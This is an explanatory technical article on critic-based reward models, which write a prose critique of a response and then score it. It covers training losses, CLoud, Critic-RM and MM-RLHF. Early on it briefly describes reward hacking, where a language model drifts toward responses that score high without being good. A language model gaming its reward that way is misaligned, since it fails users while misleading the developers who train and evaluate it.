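# Critic-based reward models: scoring a response by way of a written critique

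## Reward models and the case for writing a critique first

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a response is. The responses usually come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training a language model to be helpful requires a grade for every answer it tries, and there are far more answers than people could read. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model on them, and use it to grade the rest.

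Most reward models output only a score. A critic-based reward model first writes a critique of the response in ordinary prose, then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The design emerged during 2024.

### What a reward model is for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes as a two-stage process. Developers first train the reward model on human preferences, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model's mistakes therefore carry over to the language model. If the reward model favours long answers, the language model will drift towards them whether or not they help anyone. In bad cases, called reward hacking, the language model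 produces responses that score high without being good.

Best-of-N is a simpler use that leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds data filtering to these uses, which means using the scores to choose texts for a training set.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

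A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels can come from a person, a stronger language model, or, where a right answer exists, an automatic check. Datasets vary widely in size. Meta trained a reward model for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, on a million such pairs, while Ye and colleagues used 5,000.

A scalar reward model outputs a number without writing anything. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, the language-modelling head, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token. The new layer, called a reward head, is small and turns the internal state into one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward head takes the state at the final token, after the network has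 processed the whole prompt and response.

Training then has to make chosen responses come out ahead of rejected ones. The standard rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability that a judge prefers y⁺ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

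and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model's estimated probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response is 69 per cent. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If they were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs, and a pair that the model gets badly wrong shifts the weights more than one it already gets right.

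The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and the same loss. A score of 1.2 on its own therefore doesn't show whether the response was good. It becomes informative when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Some developers add a margin to the loss. Ye and colleagues subtract it from the gap between the two responses' scores, and make it larger when the annotator rated one response far better than the other, so the model has to score those pairs further apart. Llama 2 also used a margin, but Llama 3 dropped it because the gains had shrunk. The loss without a margin remains the common baseline.

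Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing yields 50 per cent. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so the pair in the example would count as correct even with a gap of 0.01. The first public benchmark for preference accuracy, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions where the worse answer is superficially appealing), Safety and Reasoning. Most prompts in its successor, by Malik and colleagues, have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25 per cent.

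### Two complaints about a bare number

A scalar reward model cannot write, because its language-modelling head has been replaced. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) argues that this holds scalar models back, since all their reasoning about a response has to happen implicitly within a single forward pass, meaning one trip of the text through the layers of the network. A language model that writes out its steps before answering (known as chain-of-thought) can do more computation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next one and it can keep writing for as long as the problem needs. A scalar reward model has the same number of layers to work with for a long proof as for a greeting. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models of both kinds, equates the computation a scalar model does with generating one token.

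The argument is plausible, but Ankner and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. One pass through a network with 70 billion parameters is a lot of computation, and it may be enough to judge many pairs of responses. Writing a critique probably matters most when finding the flaw in a response takes several steps of checking, as in mathematics or code.

The other complaint is that a score doesn't show why a response earned it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, call the usual output "unexplainable scalar scores". A developer who sees 1.2 against 0.4 cannot tell whether the better score came from a correct argument or from an extra paragraph of padding. Ye and colleagues make the same point about training, where it is hard to know whether a reward model has learned what the annotators valued or some surface feature that correlated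 with it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, add that training wastes information. Annotators can write down why they prefer one response, and those reasons are the expensive part of their work, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won and, at most, by how much.

Answering one of these complaints may not answer the other. A critique could make the score more accurate and still misdescribe what influenced it, or it could be pleasant to read without improving the score.

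In 2024, developers could already get written reasons from a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. A developer prompts an ordinary language model to compare two answers, explain its assessment and give a verdict. The judge needs no special training, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. But Ankner and colleagues note that such judges generally did worse than trained scalar models at picking the preferred response. Critic-based reward models were an attempt to combine written reasoning with a trained score.

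### Where the verdict comes from

That leaves three families of reward model, and the cleanest way to tell them apart is to ask where the verdict comes from.

In a scalar reward model, the reward head scores a response using only the prompt and the response. In a critic-based reward model, the reward head also takes a written critique as input. Ankner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to improve reward models. The response recommends better preference data and better preference models. According to the critique, both suggestions are correct, but the response fails to mention writing critiques out loud. The reward head then produces a score of 0.379.

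A generative reward model writes its verdict as text and has no separate reward head. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of reward models for systems that handle both images and text, gives two examples. R1-Reward writes out its reasoning and ends with "1" or "2" for the better response, while Seed-1.5-VL writes only the digit. A generative reward model can also grade a single response. The model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a critique that contains a mark from 1 to 10 for each response, and a simple rule extracts the marks.

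A model that writes a critique is critic-based or generative depending on how it then produces its verdict. The models compared in *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, all write a critique and then choose A or B, so they are all generative. A reader can at least check whether a text verdict agrees with the critique above it. If a reward head produces the verdict instead, the step from critique to number is as hidden as the scoring in a scalar model. But a reward head gives a continuous score, finer than a mark out of ten, and developers can train the head with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

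The border is not perfectly sharp. The generative model in *RLBFF* reasons in writing and ends with "Yes" or "No", but its reward is a continuous score, the difference between the log-probabilities of those two words. The model still belongs with the generative family because this score comes from the language-modelling head, not a reward head.

Scalar models are also faster. A scalar model only has to process the response once, which Zhang and colleagues, in *BaseReward*, consider its great advantage. A model that writes a critique first has to generate it token by token for every response it scores, and reinforcement learning requires a great many scores. They also warn that a critic-based model depends heavily on its critic (the part that writes the critique), and that a poorly trained critic makes the whole model worse.

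The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Zhang and colleagues call scalar models "naive" and the two-step design "critic-based". Liu and colleagues call the two-step design "semi-scalar", as does Wu (2025) in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the same models as "generative reward models". The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) has only two classes, and it puts any model that adds a written critique to its score in the generative one. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), separates models that score with a linear head from models that use next-token prediction, but a critic-based model does both. A claim about "generative reward models" may therefore include or exclude critic-based ones, depending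 on the paper.

### From human evaluators to reward heads, 2022 to 2025

The critiques in this line of work were at first meant for people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. They were working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check. They expected that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out would be easier than finding it, as with a bug in a program. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting is a video game. A human evaluator who has read the story carelessly could miss this error, but can check it in seconds after reading the critique.

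Their models could also produce a number, the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a summary contained flaws. The model computed this number from the question and the answer alone, without a critique, and one of its uses was to decide whether to ask for one. A critic-based reward model instead writes the critique first and then uses it to score the response.

In May 2024, Ye and colleagues at Cohere and the University of Oxford had a reward model read the critiques instead of a human. They used six outside language models, ranging from a small Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, to write a critique of every response in their preference data. They appended each critique to its response and trained a reward model on the combined text, with the same kind of loss as before. This method was simple because the reward model didn't write anything itself, but using it also required the outside model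 to critique each new response.

In August 2024, Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) built the critic into the reward model. Ankner and colleagues kept the language-modelling head that scalar reward models discard and added a reward head beside it, so that one network writes the critique and then scores the response. The network learned to write critiques from examples generated by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, although human-written examples would have been ideal.

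Yu and colleagues, at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced Critic-RM in November 2024 to remove that dependence. A stronger teacher is costly to run at scale, and the developer of the strongest model available has no stronger teacher to use. Critic-RM learns from critiques written by its own underlying language model. The model writes several critiques of each response, each of which scores the response from 1 to 10, and a filter keeps only the pairs in which the response people preferred has the higher average score. The filter therefore checks the critiques against human preference labels, which any reward model needs anyway.

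In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues extended the design to questions about images and video with the MM-RLHF reward model, and returned to people for the critiques. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored and ranked responses and wrote down their reasons. The reasons were accurate but too terse to be good training text for a critic, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand each one into a fuller critique, under strict instructions not to add anything the annotator had not said.

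## From critique to score, step by step

CLoud, Critic-RM and the MM-RLHF reward model each have a language-modelling head and a reward head on top of a single base model, the stack of layers that turns text into internal states.

To score a response, the network first processes the prompt x and the response y, and the language-modelling head writes a critique c, one token at a time. The reward head then takes the base model's state at the end of the whole text and computes the score:

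$$c \sim p(c \mid x, y), \qquad \text{score} = r(x, y, c)$$

The sign ∼ means that the model samples the critique from the probabilities its language-modelling head produces. Sampling is random, so the same response can get a different critique and score on a second run, unless the developer makes the model always pick the most likely token. In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues put a special token after the critique, and the reward head uses the state at that token.

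### A wrong answer to a maths problem

Ankner and colleagues print several complete evaluations, including one of a maths problem from RewardBench. The task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. This gives x = 2/x − 1, or x² + x − 2 = 0 after multiplying by x. The solutions are 1 and −2, so the right answer is −2. The rejected response sets up the equation correctly but uses −1 instead of 1 as the coefficient of x in the quadratic formula. It therefore gets the solutions 2 and −1, and answers −1.

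The CLoud model with 70 billion parameters wrote a critique of roughly 300 words, about twice the length of the response. The critique rejects the response's equation and then offers the same equation as the correction. It approves the coefficients, accepts −1 as the final answer and recommends a shorter explanation of the quadratic formula. It also recommends checking −1 against the original equation, but the model didn't do this check, which would have shown that −1 is wrong because 2/(−1) − 1 is −3.

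The reward head then gave the response a score of 0.0046. The right answer, which also got an approving critique, scored 0.0193. So the model ranked the pair correctly, even though neither critique mentions the error that separates the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.0147 gives only a 50.4 per cent probability that a judge would prefer the right answer.

The critique and the score fit together much better in an example from Yu and colleagues. A user asks the assistant about a time it had to make a difficult decision, and the rejected response tells a story about fixing a software bug. Critic-RM's critique is that the story is about solving a problem, which isn't what the user asked for. The rejected response scored 0.07, and the chosen one scored 0.97. But Yu and colleagues picked this example to show their model's advantages, while Ankner and colleagues drew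 theirs at random.

### The reward head can ignore the critique

CLoud could prefer the right answer even though both critiques approved, because the state that the reward head uses depends on the prompt and the response as well as the critique. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the network detected the sign error without the critic writing it down, or reacted to something irrelevant, such as the layout of the right answer, or to small differences in wording between the two critiques.

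The same goes for Critic-RM and MM-RLHF. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues at one point describe the reward head as scoring on the basis of the critiques, but their formula, r(x, y, c), also takes the prompt and the response as inputs. A reward head with these inputs can in principle ignore the critique. Training might teach it to favour long responses, just as it might teach a scalar model, and the critique would then have no effect on the score. Researchers therefore have to test whether the score follows the critique.

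Access to the response also gives the model a chance to recover from a bad critique. A reward head with access only to the critique would have had little basis for marking down the answer −1.

### A critic outside the model

Ye and colleagues also compute a score from a prompt, a response and a critique, but a separate language model writes the critique. They append it to the response after a short template that explains what the added text is, so the reward model simply has more text to process.

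An outside critic needs no training, and it can be much stronger than the reward model. Ye and colleagues paired a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. But the reward model still depends on the outside critic after training. They tested each reward model only with critiques from the language model that had written its training critiques, so they didn't measure what happens if a developer switches critics later, for instance because a company has withdrawn the old one.

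With the critic inside the model, a developer has only one network to run, and CLoud needs its larger teacher only during training. But the critiques can draw only on what that network has learned. If the base model gets a historical date wrong, its critiques probably will too.

### The critique as a latent variable

Preference data shows which response people chose, but usually not the critique that would explain the choice. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the critique as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that sits between the response and the preference. The probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is then a sum over all the critiques that the two responses could receive:

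$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{c^+,\,c^-} P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, c^+, c^-)\; p^*(c^+ \mid x, y^+)\; p^*(c^- \mid x, y^-)$$

The first factor is the probability that y⁺ wins, given one critique of each response. The model computes it from the two scores r(x, y⁺, c⁺) and r(x, y⁻, c⁻) with the Bradley-Terry formula. The second factor is the probability of critique c⁺ given y⁺, and the third is the probability of c⁻ given y⁻. A more likely pair of critiques therefore gets more weight in the sum.

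The star in p* stands for an oracle, an ideal source of critiques whose probabilities nobody can compute. Yu and colleagues approximate the oracle with the model's own critic, so each critique counts in proportion to how likely the critic is to write it. The same derivation gives a training loss with one term for each head.

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Take the maths problem again, and suppose that the critic always writes the same critique of the right answer. For the wrong answer, it finds the sign error 30 per cent of the time and misses it 70 per cent of the time. When the critique mentions the error, the scores give the right answer a 95 per cent chance of winning. When it doesn't, they give 55 per cent. The sum is

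$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.67$$

If the critic found the error 80 per cent of the time, the sum would rise to 0.87 without any change to the reward head. Improving the critic alone can therefore improve the whole model, provided that the reward head's score depends on the critique.

No one can compute the full sum, because there are too many possible critiques. In ordinary use the model writes one critique per response, so in this example it would give either 95 or 55 per cent, not 67. Averaging the scores from several critiques comes closer to the sum.

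The formula multiplies the probabilities of the two critiques on the assumption that the critic writes each one without access to the other response. The critic can criticise a response for being vague, but it can't point out that the other response is clearer.

### Why writing first can help

It may seem odd that a model can improve its score by reading its own writing. The critic has only the prompt and the response to work from, plus whatever the network learned in training, and the reward head could already draw on all of that. The random choices in sampling have nothing to do with what people prefer. So once x and y are known, the critique contains no further information about the preference. In the notation of information theory,

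$$I(\text{preference};\, c \mid x, y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing data can never add information about the thing the data describes.

But the theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, but most people can't name them on sight. Telling them that the factors are 89 and 97 is useful, even though it adds no information in the theorem's sense. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute, and under which computation can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument with a measure of the structure that an observer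 with limited computing power can learn from data. A critique can likewise help a reward head by stating something that the response implies but that the network couldn't work out in a single pass.

A single pass limits serial computation, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) does a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in series, unless it writes out a chain of thought. The number of layers sets the limit, and each written token gives the model another pass through them. In a network with 80 layers, a scalar model can do at most 80 layers of computation in a row between the response and the score. A model that writes a 300-token critique first makes 300 passes to write it and one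 more to produce the score, so it can do up to 24,080 layers in a row.

In theory, writing out intermediate steps greatly expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a very restricted class of problems in a single pass. They can't, for example, decide whether a string of any length has an even number of ones. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more. A critic that writes one paragraph for both short answers and long proofs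 may therefore gain least on the long proofs, which need the most steps.

The written steps also have to include useful intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests this with small transformers on problems similar to tracking a card through a long series of shuffles. With a written chain, the models were right every time at every length. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance. The paper also proves that filler text or a restatement of the question can't replace the chain, because the chain must contain the intermediate results. By this standard, most of CLoud's critique of the answer −1 was wasted on advice about tone and length. The single line "2/(−1) − 1 = −3" would have given the reward head what it needed.

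All of these results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, or what small models learn on artificial tasks. They show that a critique can make a hard judgement possible, but not that a critic trained on ordinary critiques will learn to use the extra steps.

Ye and colleagues used real preference data to test whether an outside critic helps only by passing on knowledge that the reward model lacks. They had the language model Command R+ grade responses from 0 to 10, with and without writing a critique first, so its knowledge was the same both times. On the Reasoning category of RewardBench, accuracy was 7 per cent without a critique and 37 per cent with one. They conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. But guessing would yield 50 per cent, so both figures are strangely low. The likely reason is that a pair counted as correct only if the better response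 got the higher grade, and a model that grades in whole numbers will produce many ties. Some of the improvement may have come from critiques breaking those ties rather than from better reasoning.

A human annotator's critique, by contrast, can add information even in the theorem's sense, because the annotator knows what they prefer and why, and the prompt and response don't fully determine either. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving their trained reward model the annotators' written reasons in place of its own critiques. Preference accuracy rose from 85 to 93 per cent, and the share of prompts for which the model ranked every pair of responses correctly rose from 67 to 87 per cent. Since only the critiques had changed, these gains also show that the reward head was using them.

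The test set had only 170 pairs, and the gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 71 to 100 per cent on questions with short answers, but only from 66 to 69 per cent on safety questions. The annotators who wrote the reasons had also ranked the responses, so a reason could reveal which response the annotator preferred. The 93 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy an automatic critic could reach, because a critic has no access to the annotator's decision when it scores a new response.

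### What the critiques cost

Suppose a developer uses best-of-16, and the reward model writes 8 critiques of each response and averages the scores. If each critique is 300 tokens long, choosing one answer requires

$$16 \times 8 \times 300 = 38{,}400$$

generated tokens. With one critique per response the figure is 4,800. A scalar model generates none. For comparison, if the responses are 400 tokens long, writing all 16 of them takes 6,400 tokens, so the model that judges the responses would write six times as much as the model that produced them.

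A scalar model still has to process the 16 responses, but this is quick because a transformer can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, whereas generating text requires a separate pass for every token. The 128 critiques don't depend on one another, so a developer with enough hardware can generate them in parallel and wait little longer than for a single one, though the amount of computation stays the same. Yu and colleagues list the longer running time among Critic-RM's limitations and warn that it could rule out applications that need an immediate answer.

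The two-head architecture saves some computation. The network can process the prompt and response once and reuse the resulting states for all 8 critiques. Each score then takes only one more pass after the end of the critique. With an outside critic, both networks have to process the prompt and response, and the critic may be far larger than the reward model. Ye and colleagues limited the computation by asking for critiques of "one short paragraph". Because the critic handles each response separately, computation grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas a judge that compared every pair among 16 responses would make 120 comparisons.

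A reinforcement learning run that scores a million responses, with one 300-token critique for each, must generate 300 million tokens for the critiques alone.

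## Training the critic and the reward head

A critic-based reward model uses the same set of layers to learn both how to write critiques and how to turn a prompt, a response and a critique into a score that agrees with people's preferences. CLoud, Critic-RM and the MM-RLHF reward model all learn both skills from a joint loss. They differ mainly in where the training critiques come from and whether the reward head trains on the model's own critiques or on better ones.

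### The joint loss

Take one preference pair, with a critique c⁺ of the chosen response and a critique c⁻ of the rejected one. The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{critique}}$$

The score term is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score now depends on a critique as well:

$$L_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big)$$

The critique term is the ordinary next-token loss of language models. For one critique with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

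$$L_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})$$

where c with the subscript <t stands for all the tokens before the t-th one. The total includes this sum for both critiques. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token only 0.05, the token adds 3.0. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the critique term counts.

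Both terms adjust the base model. Only the score term adjusts the reward head, and only the critique term adjusts the language-modelling head.

The score term trains the reward head's scores to reflect preferences. The head starts with random weights, so without this term its scores would be meaningless, however good the critiques were. The critique term preserves the model's ability to write critiques. Without it, the score term would keep changing the shared layers regardless of the effect on the text they produce. This damage would be easy to miss because the critiques in the training data are fixed, so the score loss could keep falling while the model lost the ability to write a sensible critique of its own.

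Ankner and colleagues keep the critique term for this reason, and also to stop the model from overfitting to the task of producing scores. They tried λ at 0.75, 1 and 1.25, but didn't test removing the term (λ = 0). The best value was 1.25 for their model with 8 billion parameters and 0.75 for the one with 70 billion.

The score term can teach the reward head to make better use of a critique, but it can't directly teach the critic to write a more useful one, because the training signal can't pass back through fixed text. With the joint loss alone, the critic learns only to imitate the critiques in its training data. Its quality therefore depends heavily on those critiques, and most of the effort in the recipes below goes into obtaining good ones. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a critic for what its critiques achieve, and *EnGRICH* includes such critics in its comparison.

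### Where the two terms come from

Yu and colleagues derive both terms of the joint loss from the sum over all possible critiques. They use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

In the invented maths example, the right answer's chance of winning was 95 per cent when the critic found the sign error (30 per cent of the time), 55 per cent when it didn't, and 67 per cent overall. The exact loss is therefore −ln 0.67, or 0.400. Averaging the losses of the two cases instead gives

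$$0.3 \times 0.051 + 0.7 \times 0.598 = 0.434$$

This average is never lower than the exact loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. A developer can estimate it from a few sampled critiques, without computing the full sum.

The example assumes that the critic already writes each critique with the same probability as the oracle would. Otherwise, the ceiling contains an extra penalty for each response, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the critic q and the oracle p*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. So the derivation gives one term for predicting the preference from the critiques and another for writing critiques as the oracle would.

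The derivation produces KL divergence in the direction KL(q ‖ p*), which penalises the critic for writing anything the oracle wouldn't write. Yu and colleagues don't have an oracle, so they approximate it with a small set of selected critiques, giving each equal probability and every other text zero. Taken literally, the penalty would then be infinite if the critic gave any probability to a critique outside the set. They warn that this direction could make the critic collapse into writing the same few things.

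They therefore reverse the KL divergence to KL(p* ‖ q), which penalises the critic for giving a low probability to any of the selected critiques. Up to a constant, this penalty equals the average next-token loss on those critiques, which is the critique term of the joint loss. After the reversal, the total is no longer the upper bound that Jensen's inequality guarantees. The derivation gives good reason to expect the two terms to work together, but it doesn't prove that minimising their sum gives the best reward model.

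### Imitating a stronger model

Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which cover general chat, instruction following and reasoning. They replaced the datasets' responses with two new ones per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to pick the better response in each pair and write a critique of each. CLoud therefore learned both preferences and critiques from a larger language model.

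The prompt for the critiques asks for a step-by-step analysis of whether the response is helpful, relevant and concise, and of any important information it lacks. It says that politeness isn't necessary and forbids numerical scores. Ankner and colleagues don't explain the ban, but if the critiques included scores, the reward head could learn to copy them and ignore the reasons. The smaller CLoud model, in its critique of the wrong answer −1, called the response concise and generally relevant, probably because the prompt's list of criteria led to training examples that comment on these qualities whether or not they matter.

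Training has three steps. The model first learns to write critiques from the 405B model's examples, using only the critique term of the loss. It then writes a new critique of every response in the dataset. Finally, Ankner and colleagues add a reward head with random weights and train the whole network on the joint loss, using the model's own critiques in place of the 405B model's.

The critique term does an unusual job in the third step, because the model is now imitating itself. At the start it has nothing to learn from these critiques. It already gives each one the probability with which it would write it, so the pushes from different critiques cancel out on average:

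$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big] = 0$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a critique would push them. These pushes cancel until the score term moves the shared layers. After that, they pull the model back towards the critic it was at the end of the first step, so the critique term can preserve the critic but can't improve it.

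CLoud also worked best with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) than a scalar model. At both model sizes, its best rate was a fifth of the scalar model's. The 8B version did best with one pass through the data, compared with two for the scalar model of the same size. Smaller adjustments may have helped because they disturb the critic less. CLoud's best rate was the lowest that Ankner and colleagues tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

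### Filtering the model's own critiques

Critic-RM is trained on critiques written by its own base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues combined public preference datasets with pairs they built themselves. For example, they had two Llama models solve mathematics problems from existing test collections, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't.

The model writes ten critiques of every response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The instructions vary by subject. For mathematics, the model must solve the problem itself before comparing its solution with the response. For code, it must look for syntax errors, logical errors and crashes. CLoud's general prompt includes neither instruction, and its critic approved the answer −1 without checking it against the equation.

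The filter then compares the average marks of the two responses. Suppose the ten marks for the chosen response average 7.4 and those for the rejected one average 6.1. This matches the preference label, so the pair stays in the training data. If the averages were reversed, the filter would remove the pair and all twenty critiques, because critiques that favour the wrong response probably contain an error.

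This filter is coarse. It uses only the marks, not the text, so a critique that gives a bad response a low mark for a silly reason will pass. Because it averages the marks, a pair can stay even if some of its critiques favour the wrong response. The filter also removes the pairs that the model misjudges, which are the ones it has most to learn from.

Despite this, Yu and colleagues found that training on the unfiltered data gave poor results, especially on Chat Hard, the trick questions in RewardBench. This is a little surprising, since the filter removes difficult pairs, but the wrong critiques of those pairs apparently did more harm than the extra pairs did good. One could instead keep the difficult pairs and look for better critiques of them, perhaps by sampling more than ten, but the filter doesn't do this.

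In a second stage, Yu and colleagues tried two ways of improving the critiques of the remaining pairs. In one, the model receives all the critiques of a response and writes a summary that keeps the most common reasonable points, which should remove errors that appear in only one critique. They repeat this with the critiques in different orders to get more varied summaries. In the other, the model rates the quality of each critique from 1 to 10, and they keep the best two.

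Ranking and summarising both helped. Ranking gave slightly higher overall accuracy on RewardBench (90.5 against 89.6 per cent), but summarising did better on SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit (67.9 against 66.2 per cent).

Both have the same weakness because the model has to judge its own work. If it misunderstands some type of problem, all ten critiques may contain the same mistake. A summary would then keep the mistake because it is common, and a ranking might place critiques that contain it near the top. The human labels reveal such a mistake only if it reverses the average marks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model must already have some ability to write critiques, and they tested only one base model.

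### When to train which skill

Critic-RM also changes the weights of the two terms during training. Yu and colleagues noticed that a critic benefits from repeated training on varied critiques, but reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same preference pairs more than once. With fixed weights, a developer would have to choose between an undertrained critic and an overfitted reward head.

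Their solution is to train the critic first and the reward head late. The loss at time t is

$$L(t) = \lambda(t)\, L_{\text{critique}} + \big(1 - \lambda(t)\big)\, L_{\text{score}}$$

Training lasts two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. In the first epoch λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques and the reward head doesn't change at all. In the second,

$$\lambda = 1 - 0.9\,s$$

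where s is the fraction of that epoch already completed. The weight of the critique term falls from 1 at the start to 0.55 halfway through and 0.1 at the end, while the weight of the score term rises from 0 to 0.9. The two are equal a little after the halfway point. The remaining 0.1 means that the critique term never disappears, so the model is still practising critiques when training ends.

Yu and colleagues compared this schedule with constant weights and with the reverse order, scores first and critiques second. Both gave lower accuracy. The result for the reverse order fits their explanation, because a critic trained last keeps changing the shared layers after the reward head has learned to use them.

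They also varied the number of epochs, training the reward head only in the final epoch each time. Two epochs worked better than one, and a third gave no further improvement. They published these comparisons as bar charts without exact figures, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

CLoud follows a similar order in separate steps, training the critic first and then using the joint loss, but it keeps λ constant during the joint training. Nobody has compared gradually changing the weights with CLoud's separate steps while keeping the critiques the same.

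### Expanding annotators' notes

The human notes behind MM-RLHF's critiques were slow to produce because annotators also had to score every response for helpfulness, ethics, and faithfulness to the image. Annotating one image question that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes on average.

Zhang and colleagues also used ties, which would otherwise provide no preference. If all the responses to a question were equally poor, the annotator supplied a correct answer as the chosen response. If they were equally good, the annotator added errors to one of them to create a rejected response. This process produced more than 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions.

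Training on the annotators' original notes brought little benefit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the notes' brevity and conversational style. The versions expanded by GPT-4o worked better, even though GPT-4o was instructed not to add anything new. A note such as "wrong number of dogs" (an invented example) gives the critic only a few tokens to train on. If the critic learns to write such notes, the network also makes only a few extra passes before the reward head scores the response. A full sentence spells out the comparison by naming the object and giving its number in both the response and the image.

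When expanding a critique, GPT-4o may add a mistaken detail despite its instructions, and the critic then learns to imitate that detail as if an annotator had written it.

The loss is the simplest of the three. Zhang and colleagues add the critique term and the score term without weighting, and train both heads together from the start.

### Keeping critiques that lead to a correct answer

Whether someone can use a critique to fix the response is a stronger test of its quality than agreement with a preference label, which is weak evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of critiques around this idea in *MMC*. Their critic evaluates another model's answers to questions about images, charts and diagrams, and that model, the actor, then revises its answers.

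They first collect right and wrong solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching possibilities, mostly along the promising branches. Each branch is a reasoning step of at most 30 tokens. To estimate a step's value, the actor completes the solution several times from that point. The estimate is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

The resulting tree shows where solutions diverge. For each wrong solution, the method finds the last step it shares with a correct one. The model then compares the two continuations from that step and writes a critique of the mistake. This is much easier than finding a mistake in a solution on its own, so the actor can write the critiques without a stronger model. Correct solutions all get the critique "No corrections needed."

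The filter applies only to critiques of wrong solutions. The actor receives the question, its wrong solution and the critique, and writes ten revisions. The critique stays in the training set if at least three of the ten reach the right answer.

This tests the content of a critique in a way that Critic-RM's average marks can't. A critique that identifies the wrong sign might change the answer from −1 to −2, but one that suggests adding a brief explanation of the quadratic formula probably wouldn't. The test needs questions with known answers, so it wouldn't work for a request for advice on a difficult conversation. It also requires ten more solutions for every critique.

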